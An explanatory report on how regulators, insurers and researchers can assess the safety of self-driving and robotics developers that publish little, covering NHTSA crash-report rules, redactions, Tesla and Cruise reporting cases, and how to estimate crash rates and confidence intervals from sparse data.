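# Assessing the safety of self-driving and robotics developers that publish no safety evidence

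## What the law lets a developer keep to itself

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that controls a machine moving in the physical world, such as a car, truck or robot. A fault in such a system can injure people who never chose to use it, such as pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. US federal law lets a company put a self-driving car on public roads without publishing a safety argument, a mileage total or any test results. Some companies publish a great deal anyway, while others publish slogans or almost nothing. Regulators, insurers and researchers who assess companies that publish little must rely on evidence that someone else produced or that the company was required to hand over.

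### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human supervises at all times. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which are designed to do all the driving, at least under some conditions. A Level 3 system may still prompt a human to take over, a Level 4 system needs no human while it stays within its conditions, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere a person could. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, described an ADS in a December 2024 proposal as a system that drives "without any expectation of an attentive human driver".

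The SAE levels are a poor guide to how capable the technology is. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, handles junctions, roundabouts and traffic lights, yet Tesla classes it as Level 2. Tesla's *Article 39* dossier, the safety evidence it assembled for European approval, defends this classification by quoting the SAE standard, under which a level expresses the "design intention" for a feature. The developer therefore picks the level when it decides who is responsible for watching the road. That choice affects how much outsiders can learn, because federal rules require less crash reporting for Level 2 systems.

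A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer intends it to work. One company might limit its cars to the surface streets of a single sunny city, another to motorways. A crash rate means little unless the ODD is known, because crashes are more common in some places than in others. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the human crash rates it uses as benchmarks. On the kinds of street where it operates, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If a developer announced a low crash rate but kept its ODD secret, readers couldn't tell whether the rate was due to good software or to driving in a place where crashes are less common, such as Phoenix.

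### Self-certification

No US federal agency approves driving software before sale. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards if it suspects a problem. NHTSA (2020) restated its longstanding position that its test procedures govern only the agency's own compliance testing, and that a manufacturer does not have to design a vehicle so that the agency can run those tests on it.

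The standards mostly concern equipment, and none sets a driving test that software must pass. NHTSA is now rewriting several of them for driverless vehicles, including those on brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and rearview mirrors. Congress has been considering a broader law, but in June 2026 the law firm Covington (2026) still called the path to a comprehensive federal framework uncertain.

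Tesla's Cybercab shows how this system works. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of these cars, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. Tesla had certified that they met every applicable standard, and NHTSA did not open an audit of that certification until the day they entered service. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the audit as an examination of the process and technical data behind the certification. The agency wants to know, among other things, how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to a car without a driver. The audit is mainly about equipment, so even if it fully vindicated Tesla, the public would still not know how well a Cybercab drives.

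In Europe, unlike the United States, a carmaker needs approval before sale. FSD conflicts with the international rules on driver assistance that European regulators apply, but Article 39 of the EU's approval regulation allows exemptions for new technology if the maker can show at least equivalent safety. Tesla compiled its dossier for this reason. It already sold the same product in the United States without needing one.

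### Four steps from open to silent

The claim that a developer "publishes nothing" is vague, so it helps to grade disclosure on four levels: peer-reviewed studies with downloadable data, a published safety case or safety report, headline statistics without method or data, and nothing.

Waymo is on the most open step because a sceptic can change many of the choices behind its safety figures and see how the results change. In late November 2026 its safety website covered 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to the end of June. Anyone can download the miles for each city, the benchmark figures and a list of crashes with their federal report numbers, then match the crashes against NHTSA's records and redo the calculations. Waymo calculates that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. A sceptic might question several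 of the company's choices, though they may all be reasonable. It leaves freeways out of the comparison, raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police, and excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a crash record, which covers what has already happened, it has to be convincing before the vehicle goes on the road. Waymo separates the two and says that its crash statistics do not determine whether a new software release is "safe enough".

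Tesla's European dossier is closer to a safety report than to a full safety case, but it belongs on this second step. In September 2026, it reported major collision rates 40% to 69% lower with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. It also listed over 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities. Tesla is fairly frank about the weaknesses of its fleet studies. It calls the results observational, not causal, because the studies do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and because drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Tesla is less careful with other figures. It says its engineers drove 793,000 miles in Europe with no collisions "due to" FSD's performance, a wording that leaves Tesla to judge the cause. Even taken at face value, at 95% confidence a clean record over that distance cannot rule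 out a true rate of nearly four such collisions per million miles.

Headline statistics are the third step. Two US senators cited several from Tesla's leadership in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and Elon Musk, the chief executive, displayed a chart that read "85% less crashes". A listener cannot tell from these claims which crashes Tesla counted or which drivers it used for comparison.

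Tesla's US safety page is more informative than its executives because it explains the method, though as of March 2026 it did not include a data file. To estimate how often the average American driver has a major collision, Tesla used federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. It had no comparable federal figure for minor collisions, so it took the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas and applied it to the whole country. The "US average" for minor collisions therefore depends partly on Tesla's own data. The senators also objected to the major-collision figure, because Tesla counts airbag deployments in its own cars and compares them with the broader category of towed vehicles. Tesla responds that the other federal databases fit worse, because one includes a lot of minor damage and another is limited to deaths. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety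 researcher Philip Koopman examined the fine print of an earlier version of the page and concluded that none of the headline claims held up. His criticism of the comparison seems right, but without the underlying counts nobody outside Tesla can work out how large the error is.

Companies covered by NHTSA's Standing General Order would find it hard to stay completely silent, because the order has required named companies to report certain crashes since 2021, and at least part of each report becomes public. Tesla came close with its robotaxi service in Austin. For most of a year, it was the only operator of automated driving systems to redact the narrative of every crash it reported, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Tesla released all 17 narratives in May 2026, and they showed that the redactions had hidden both favorable and unfavorable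 information. Electrek judged that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that in at least two, a remote operator appeared to be driving the car over a network link.

Tesla thus falls on three of the four steps, depending on the product, country and month. In June 2026, after Tesla had released the robotaxi narratives, the senators were still complaining about redacted crash reports for FSD. An assessor should grade each product as of a specific date, and be wary of calling a whole company open or secretive.

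### Who has to judge, and with what powers

NHTSA can order anyone to file reports or answer specific questions. It treats both ADS and Level 2 software as motor vehicle equipment, so it can pursue a software defect much as it would a brake defect. NHTSA counted 106 companies under its Standing General Order in a Federal Register notice (2026). A company that NHTSA has not named does not have to report crashes under that order.

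Some states can go further because they issue permits. For years, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that it had done so to just two companies. One was Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023 Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire engine. Short of a ban, the DMV could do little except persuade Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. That October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise lost its permits after claims that it had shown officials a video of the crash and paused it before the dragging. Since April 2026 the DMV has been able to cut a fleet, shrink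 its operational design domain (ODD), shorten its operating hours or require a person in the vehicle. None of these powers would have helped the DMV see the rest of the video, so a regulator that can compel answers may still need an independent way to check them.

An insurer decides whether to cover a developer, at what price and with which exclusions. It can make data a condition of cover, or assume the worst and charge a higher premium, but it cannot order anyone to hand data over. It also holds claims records that the developer did not write. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, led a peer-reviewed study of 3.8 million Waymo miles, which found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily injury claims. But a rich enough developer can limit the insurer's leverage by carrying much of its own risk.

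Researchers, including journalists and safety campaigners, decide only what to tell the public and how confidently. They can watch the vehicles, test one if they can obtain it, and read whatever is public. They can also request government records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses. These requests and lawsuits are slow and do not directly force the company to disclose anything, but they have produced the best available test of the arguments for secrecy.

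### The case for keeping quiet

Developers have real reasons to withhold safety data, and the one they press hardest is trade secrecy. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter about data on eight crashes, Tesla told NHTSA that disclosure would expose details of its software, the data its cars record and transmit, and how it investigates incidents. The strongest version of the argument is that a crash narrative attached to a software version is a test result for that version. A rival with hundreds of these narratives could see what failed, where, and how soon an update fixed it, without driving any of the miles. The Drive reported that Tesla made a similar argument in court, warning that competitors could "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software. Confidentiality can also serve the public interest, since companies that expect publication may tell the regulator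 as little as they can.

In March 2026 the court ruled partly in Tesla's favour on a *Washington Post* request for NHTSA's crash data on driver assistance, according to the summary in FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). NHTSA could withhold Tesla's software versions and crash narratives, but it had not justified withholding other manufacturers' data. Whether releasing Tesla's ODD information would cause foreseeable harm remained in dispute. The test is how a particular company customarily treats the information, so a history of secrecy strengthens its legal claim to keep that information secret. The rest of the industry's practice is irrelevant to the test, so Waymo's openness does not weaken Tesla's claim. The judge also accepted that Tesla had come to rely on NHTSA's habit of granting its requests.

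Developers have a good trade-secret argument for withholding software versions, but a much weaker one for withholding mileage, which reveals little about how a system works. Waymo, which competes in the same business, publishes its mileage by city.

Litigation gives developers another reason to withhold safety evidence. In February 2026 a federal judge upheld a $243 million jury verdict against Tesla over a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a Model S equipped with Autopilot, an older Tesla driver-assistance system, killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. Tesla was expected to appeal (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Verdicts of that size make a candid safety document look dangerous, because it has to list known hazards and the risk that remains after the fixes, and a plaintiff's lawyer could read that list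 to a jury as proof that the company knew. A developer that never wrote such a document, or never published it, may be better off in court. Even Waymo does not publish who was at fault in its crashes, on the ground that fault is a legal determination. Still, plaintiffs can often obtain internal documents through the court, so withholding evidence is a less reliable protection against lawsuits than against public scrutiny.

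Another argument for withholding data is that people will misuse raw numbers, and they do. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 Austin robotaxi crashes, got one crash every 57,000 miles, and compared that with Tesla's figure of 229,000 miles between minor collisions for an average driver. The comparison makes the robotaxis look four times worse. But robotaxi operators report very slight contacts that most human drivers would never report. In 41% of the Waymo collisions for which Waymo estimated the change in speed, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. This difference in reporting could explain some of Fortune's gap, perhaps much of it. However, Fortune had to estimate the mileage, and it could not separate minor crashes from serious ones because Tesla had redacted the narratives. Flawed comparisons like this are a reason to publish the mileage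 and the severity of each crash along with the count, and they do little to justify publishing less.

An assessor still has quite a few sources of evidence when a developer publishes no safety evidence. These sources differ mainly in how much the developer can influence them.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Does the developer control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety pages | The developer | Yes |
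| Federal crash reports | The developer, on NHTSA's order | Partly: it writes the narrative and can request redactions |
| State testing and permit records | The developer, under state rules | Partly: it logs the events, but the state defines them |
| Federal defect investigations | NHTSA, often from the developer's data | Partly: it supplies answers and can ask for confidentiality |
| Patents and technical traces | Mostly the developer | Largely: it chooses what to file or release |
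| Outside tests | Independent testers | No, though it may control access to the vehicle |
| Lawsuits | Both sides and the court | Partly: it can settle or ask the court to seal documents |
| Insiders and bystanders | Employees, passengers, emergency crews | No, though contracts may discourage employees |
| Insurance claims | Claimants and insurers | Mostly no, but it often holds the mileage |

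## Reading the federal crash reports

The Standing General Order is the main source of public crash data on companies that publish no safety evidence. NHTSA issued it to find safety defects, and it has helped the agency do so. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's summary of an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas, cites these crash reports as the reason for opening the investigation. The reports are a weaker guide to how safe a company is, because the company writes them itself, may never learn of some crashes, and can hide the most informative part.

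### Which crashes a company must report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. Its list of companies includes carmakers such as Ford, suppliers such as Bosch, and robotaxi and truck developers. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report crashes. The order covers only public roads, so the data do not include crashes on test tracks or in warehouses.

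A listed company has to report a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. Even a failed attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement. A company therefore can't leave out a crash because the software handed back control, or the driver grabbed the wheel, a few seconds before impact. NHTSA defended the 30-second window in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its reply to public comments on the order, arguing that handovers take time and that drivers can be confused about who is driving.

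The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash, which may be well after the crash. Notice means information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report even allegations it has not verified. It may also have to report a crash in which its vehicle touched nothing, such as when a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two other cars collide as a result.

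Whether and how soon the company must then file a report depends on the crash's outcome and the type of system. A "vulnerable road user" here is anyone who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so motorcyclists count along with pedestrians and cyclists.

| Most serious outcome | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital for treatment, a vulnerable road user struck, or an airbag deployed | Within five days | Within five days |
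| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the automated one | No report | No report |

These outcomes count for anyone in the crash, so an airbag that fires in the other car is enough.

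Earlier versions of the order also covered Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Now, if a car on driver assistance leaves the road and hits a tree hard enough to need towing, its maker need not tell NHTSA unless an airbag deploys or someone goes to hospital. NHTSA applies a stricter rule to automated driving systems because, it says, they do all the driving and so deserve more scrutiny. That reasoning makes sense for a system that keeps a car in its lane on a motorway, but less for FSD, which handles city junctions and which Tesla hopes to turn into a driverless system on cars it has already sold.

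The 2025 amendment also makes trends hard to interpret. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the agency's justification for the paperwork, says the previous version required companies to report all crashes involving an automated driving system. NHTSA added minimum reporting thresholds to filter out minor bumps in which another vehicle hit a stationary one. A robotaxi company's reported crash count could therefore have fallen in the summer of 2025 even if its driving did not improve.

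NHTSA also dropped the requirement that companies confirm each month when they had nothing to report. This deletion matters more for judging a developer that publishes no safety evidence. A company with no reports may have had no crashes, not heard about its crashes, failed to file reports, or had no vehicles on the road. The public data no longer help to separate these explanations.

NHTSA also extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. It argued that its follow-up often did not begin for several days, and that most companies contact it directly about a particularly noteworthy crash. The change probably makes little difference to outsiders, because NHTSA updates the public data only monthly.

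A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also ask the Justice Department to sue for the missing information. The reporting duty will end in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the order on 24 April 2025, unless the agency extends it. NHTSA plans to turn the duty into a permanent regulation.

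### Crashes the company never hears about

The notice rule leaves the largest known gap in the Level 2 data. A robotaxi company monitors its own fleet and usually knows about a crash almost at once, but a carmaker might never find out about a crash in a car it sold years ago. In May 2026, Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organization that tests cars, gave NHTSA the example of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. It drew on an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted it.

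Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed the program to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any manufacturer that can receive data from its vehicles, or monitor how they perform, to identify and report crashes.

NHTSA kept its definition, replying that notice includes information from any source, not just data the car transmits. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because Ford had no notice from any source for two weeks in one case and a month in the other, and the order did not require it to look for crashes.

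NHTSA warns in its guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes simply because it knows about more. This can make it look less safe than a company that knows less. Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, according to the Electrek investigation *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert, who is often critical of Tesla, accepts that its drivers probably cover more miles on driver assistance than any other carmaker's. For both reasons, the 85% share is not a measure of how safe Tesla is relative to other carmakers.

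Several commenters on the order asked NHTSA to require more, including fleet mileage, near misses and independent verification of the reports. NHTSA refused, mostly because of the extra burden on companies. It called the order an "early-warning mechanism" that was never meant to support comparisons between companies, and said it could request mileage in any investigation.

The burden looks light by NHTSA's figures. It expects about 9,600 submissions a year at two hours each, which would cost the industry about $2.4 million in staff time, or roughly $23,000 per listed company. A robotaxi operator already knows how far its fleet has driven and could add that number to a monthly form with very little work. The burden argument is stronger for Level 2 systems, because some carmakers would have to build a way to collect the mileage. NHTSA also has a fair point that verification would delay reports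 it wants while the evidence is fresh.

### What a company can black out

A company may claim that three fields contain confidential business information: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD), and the narrative, a free-text account of the crash. NHTSA ruled out such claims for everything else on the form, so the public can still see the place, the month, the vehicle's speed, the object it hit and the reported severity.

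To hide a field, the company ticks a box next to it and sends NHTSA a letter justifying the confidentiality claim. In the narrative, it must also bracket the words it wants to hide. If the company files the paperwork properly, NHTSA immediately withholds the material until its chief counsel rules on the claim. The order tells companies to keep these claims narrow, but Tesla has redacted entire narratives.

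Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". NHTSA answered that federal law bars it from releasing such material to third parties, including state governments. So a state transport department investigating a pattern of crashes sees the same redacted narrative as the public. NHTSA said it would keep reviewing whether it could release more.

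In May 2026 Tesla released the narratives of 17 robotaxi crashes, a rare chance to check what redaction had concealed. According to Electrek's summaries, another road user ran into the Tesla in eight of the crashes, usually while it was stopped at a light or a stop sign. In five, the automated system drove into something stationary: a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a utility pole, a curb and a parked tow truck. In two, a remote operator was driving. One of the remaining two involved a dog that ran into the road, and in the other a punctured tire touched a curb as the car pulled over.

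An outsider could have worked out some of this from the public fields. For example, if a Tesla was stationary when it and an SUV collided, the SUV must have been moving. But those fields would not have shown that remote operators were driving in some crashes. In July 2025, a robotaxi stopped and failed to continue, so the safety monitor in the car asked for help. A remote operator took over, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, after a similar request, a remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

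Remote operators caused both crashes, but with the narratives hidden, an analyst could have blamed the software for steering into a fixed object. Their role is arguably more worrying than a software fault would be for a company that wants to remove its safety monitors, since remote operators are the backup when the software gets stuck.

### Matching hidden crashes to public ones

Tesla's reversal did not extend to its Level 2 systems. On 1 September 2026 Lambert reported that Tesla was still redacting all three fields on virtually every Autopilot and FSD report, and had redacted 99.9% of the narratives. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of theirs. The March 2026 court ruling lets NHTSA keep withholding the Tesla narratives, but Tesla's decision to publish its robotaxi narratives makes it harder to believe that a crash narrative is always a valuable secret.

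Electrek's reporters get around the redactions by matching federal reports to crashes that the local press covered, often as ordinary accidents. A report still shows the city, month, vehicle, road type, speed before the crash and time in Coordinated Universal Time. The reporters convert that to local time, compare it with the time the police gave, and check that the city, vehicle and fatal outcome match. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in November, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, that an ongoing investigation had identified another three deadly crashes in the federal records.

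This kind of match is convincing when somebody has died, because few cities have two fatal crashes involving the same model in the same month, let alone at the same hour. Matching works much less well for a crash that deployed an airbag but injured nobody, because the local paper may not have reported it. A successful match shows only that Tesla reported its system as engaged within 30 seconds of a known crash, not what the system did.

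### Late and incomplete reports

Federal reports can be unreliable even when nothing is redacted, because companies may file them late. On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting (AQ25002). NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes numerous reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crash, although the rules then required most of them within one or five days of learning about the crash. Tesla sent many of them in a single batch. It blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

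NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 25 September 2025, lists 123 crash reports that the agency suspected were late. NHTSA asked when Tesla first received notice of each crash, because a report filed months after a crash is still on time if the company has only just learned of it. The agency also had information about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla, allegedly with Autopilot or FSD engaged. Those crashes might be missing from the federal data, so it told Tesla to list every such case.

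NHTSA dropped its demand for the full list in a revised letter on 10 October, also titled *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). In the new letter, the agency asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which Tesla had reportedly blamed on a drunk driver. It also asked whether Tesla had finished searching its older data for crashes it had missed.

The most revealing new question was what Tesla does when a customer or a lawsuit alleges that the system was engaged but Tesla's vehicle data do not support the claim. Under the order, the allegation alone is enough to require a report. If Tesla left out crashes because its own data contradicted the allegation, it would be deciding which disputed crashes the government hears about.

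Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025 and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty since then, so it is still unclear whether the problem only delayed reports or also lost some. Counts of Tesla crashes from this period should therefore be treated as minimums.

Cruise promptly reported its October 2023 crash to NHTSA, but did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty under a consent order. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The two penalties were small compared with the current maximum of $139 million, and losing its California permits probably hurt Cruise more.

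Nobody could have caught this omission by checking the form alone. It was a prompt report of a serious crash that another driver had started, and the details it included were accurate.

### Why "engaged" does not mean "at fault"

Even an accurate report can mislead readers. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, went straight where the road required a right turn, crossed a lawn and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software, FSD, was on, according to *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026). The NTSB's preliminary findings, in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), support his claim that he had engaged FSD, but data from the car showed that he had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a street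 with a 30 mph limit.

Under the Standing General Order, this counts as a fatal crash with a Level 2 system engaged, so a tally of "FSD deaths" from the federal data would include it, even though a human had commanded the speed. Covering Katy News reported that prosecutors had charged the driver with manslaughter.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The data explain why the car was going so fast, but not why the driver kept his foot on the accelerator or whether the system's design contributed. The evidence so far strongly suggests the cause was not a simple software failure, but it is too early to conclude more than that.

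Within days of the crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, announced on X that the driver had pressed the accelerator to 100%, reached 73 mph and kept pressing even after the crash, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. This kind of detail belongs in a crash narrative, but Tesla redacts nearly all of its Level 2 narratives as confidential. The NTSB later confirmed the main point of Elluswamy's account. But Tesla has an obvious reason to speak up when the details of a crash clear its software and stay quiet otherwise, so the crashes it explains publicly are unlikely to be typical of the ones it reports.

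### A checklist for reading one report

NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets that anyone can download. The steps below are for reading a single report. Cleaning the whole file and calculating rates from it are separate tasks.

1. **Find the latest version.** An update keeps the original report number and gets a new version number. The "Same Incident ID" field links reports from different companies about one crash, though it can fail if the vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong.
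2. **Check the type of automation.** Companies have sometimes labeled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and the reverse. NHTSA puts reports that leave the type unclear in a separate "Other" file. Some of these refer the reader to the narrative, which is no help if the company has redacted it.
3. **Compare the month of the crash with the submission date.** If the gap is long, look at the "source" field to see how the company found out. A lawsuit or news story suggests that it learned late. Some of the Tesla reports in NHTSA's audit gave the source as "Internal Data Process Review", which suggests that Tesla found the crash while going back through its own data.
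4. **Treat the severity as provisional.** The first report may not say whether anyone was hurt. The company has to pass on new information about serious crashes if it receives any, but it has no duty to seek it out.
5. **Look at the speeds and the damage before reading the narrative.** They give a rough idea of who hit whom, and the narrative should agree with them.
6. **Establish who was in control during the last 30 seconds.** It could have been the software, the person in the driver's seat or a remote operator. If a driver took over one second before impact, they may have been trying to escape a situation that the software had created, so a late takeover does not clear the software.
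7. **Follow the narrative to the end of the event.** It should say what the vehicle did after the first impact and when it finally stopped. The Cruise report failed on exactly this point.
8. **Record which fields the company redacted, and draw no conclusion about fault from that alone.** Tesla's robotaxi redactions hid favorable details too.
9. **Look for a second account.** Police reports, local news, owners' complaints to NHTSA and NTSB investigations are the likeliest places. If there isn't one, cite the report as the company's version of events.

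## Working out a crash rate when the mileage is secret

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, which for vehicles usually means the miles driven over the same period. When a company keeps its mileage secret, an assessor has to correct the crash count and estimate the miles. Mistakes in either can make a fleet that drives about as well as people look four times worse than they do, which may have happened to Tesla's robotaxis in early 2026.

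### Cleaning the federal file

NHTSA's file on automated driving systems has many more rows than crashes. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) started with 3,773 filings on crashes up to August 2026. Keeping only the latest version of each report left 3,336. Jang then removed 83 in which the system was not verified as engaged and 222 in parking lots, and merged reports that different companies had filed about the same crash. That left 2,668 distinct incidents, so counting rows would overstate the crash rate by about 40%.

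Most of the duplicates between companies arose because General Motors filed alongside Cruise, which it owned, and Transdev, a contractor that handled Waymo's test drivers, filed alongside Waymo. The "Same Incident ID" field identifies nearly all of these duplicates, and Jang found only five pairs that it missed.

The field recording who was driving is less reliable. For a car with nobody in it, Waymo enters "None", while Cruise always entered "Remote". An analyst who keeps only the "None" rows for 2021 to 2024 gets 456 crashes, of which 455 are Waymo's, and may think they describe the whole industry. Adding the "Remote" rows raises the total to 576, but may include crashes in which a person was steering from elsewhere. Tesla's reports also make remote driving hard to identify. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of Tesla, found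 five robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Tesla had reported the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five, and in two it had mentioned the remote operator only in the narrative, not in the driver field.

Tow-aways are a misleading sign of a serious crash when one of the vehicles is automated. In Jang's data, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and the other party's vehicle in 159. Fleet operators tow a car whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if the only damage is to a sensor. Damage can't explain the gap, since the automated vehicle is usually standing still when someone hits it. Counting every tow as serious makes reversing crashes look ten times more common among automated vehicles than among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other party's vehicle, the serious group contained no reversing crashes.

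The last step is to remove crashes that a human driver would never have reported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, read the narratives of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged by hand whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. Jang had a language model apply a similar test and got 36% for the same years. The result therefore depends a good deal on who or what classifies the crashes, and nobody can apply the test to a narrative the company has redacted.

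### Estimating the miles

Earnings statements are the usual starting point. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) charts "Cumulative Paid Robotaxi Miles" on an axis that ends at 2.5 million, but the line has no figures. The same page lists the San Francisco Bay Area, where a safety driver supervises Tesla's FSD software, alongside cities where the cars drive unsupervised. If the chart includes Bay Area miles, it covers more driving than the federal crash file on automated driving systems, because a crash in a supervised car belongs in the separate Level 2 file.

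Statements on earnings calls can help to separate a developer's mileage by location. According to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Tesla had driven about 250,000 robotaxi miles in Austin and over 1 million in the Bay Area by October 2025. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reported that customers had traveled 2.5 million paid miles by July 2026, only 380,000 of them without a safety monitor in the car.

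Paid miles also leave out the driving between passengers. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged at least possibly reportable, 31 involved an empty car. If empty cars crash about as often per mile as occupied ones, a robotaxi fleet's total mileage could be nearly twice its paid mileage.

Fleet size gives a rough check on mileage claims. Volunteers who log the license plates of robotaxis they see can establish a minimum number of cars, and regulators sometimes publish an estimate. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a review of a complaint about speeding in school zones, put the number of Tesla robotaxis at 1,000. But a thousand cars could cover 600,000 miles a month if each drove 20 miles a day, or 4.5 million if each drove 150. A fleet count can therefore rule out an absurd claim, but it is too imprecise to stand in for a mileage figure. State filings, such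 as California's mileage reports for test vehicles, are better where they exist.

An assessor should write down low, middle and high estimates of the mileage, with the reason for each, and calculate a crash rate from each estimate.

### How much a small count can tell

Crashes are rare and mostly independent, so statisticians usually model the number of crashes with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of any particular count when the true average is known. An assessor needs to work backwards, from the number of crashes to the averages that could plausibly have produced it.

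For 14 crashes, the 95% interval runs from 7.7 to 23.5. If the true average were 7.7, 14 or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 23.5, 14 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. For any count *k* above zero, a spreadsheet gives the two ends as `CHISQ.INV(0.025, 2*k)/2` and `CHISQ.INV(0.975, 2*k+2)/2`. Dividing the miles by each end gives the range in miles per crash. The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in the mileage or crashes that aren't comparable.

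If a fleet drives *n* miles without an event, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its true rate at about 3/*n*, because a fleet that averages three events over that distance would still see none about 5% of the time. On Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, its AI chief cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even taken at face value, that record is compatible with nearly eight notable incidents per million miles. Human drivers in the places Teoh and colleagues studied had about four police-reported crashes per million miles. The claim also depends on what "notable" means, since Motorhead counts three driverless Tesla crashes a month in the federal file from May to July.

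A death rate takes far more miles to establish. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no worse than that average, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, by the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

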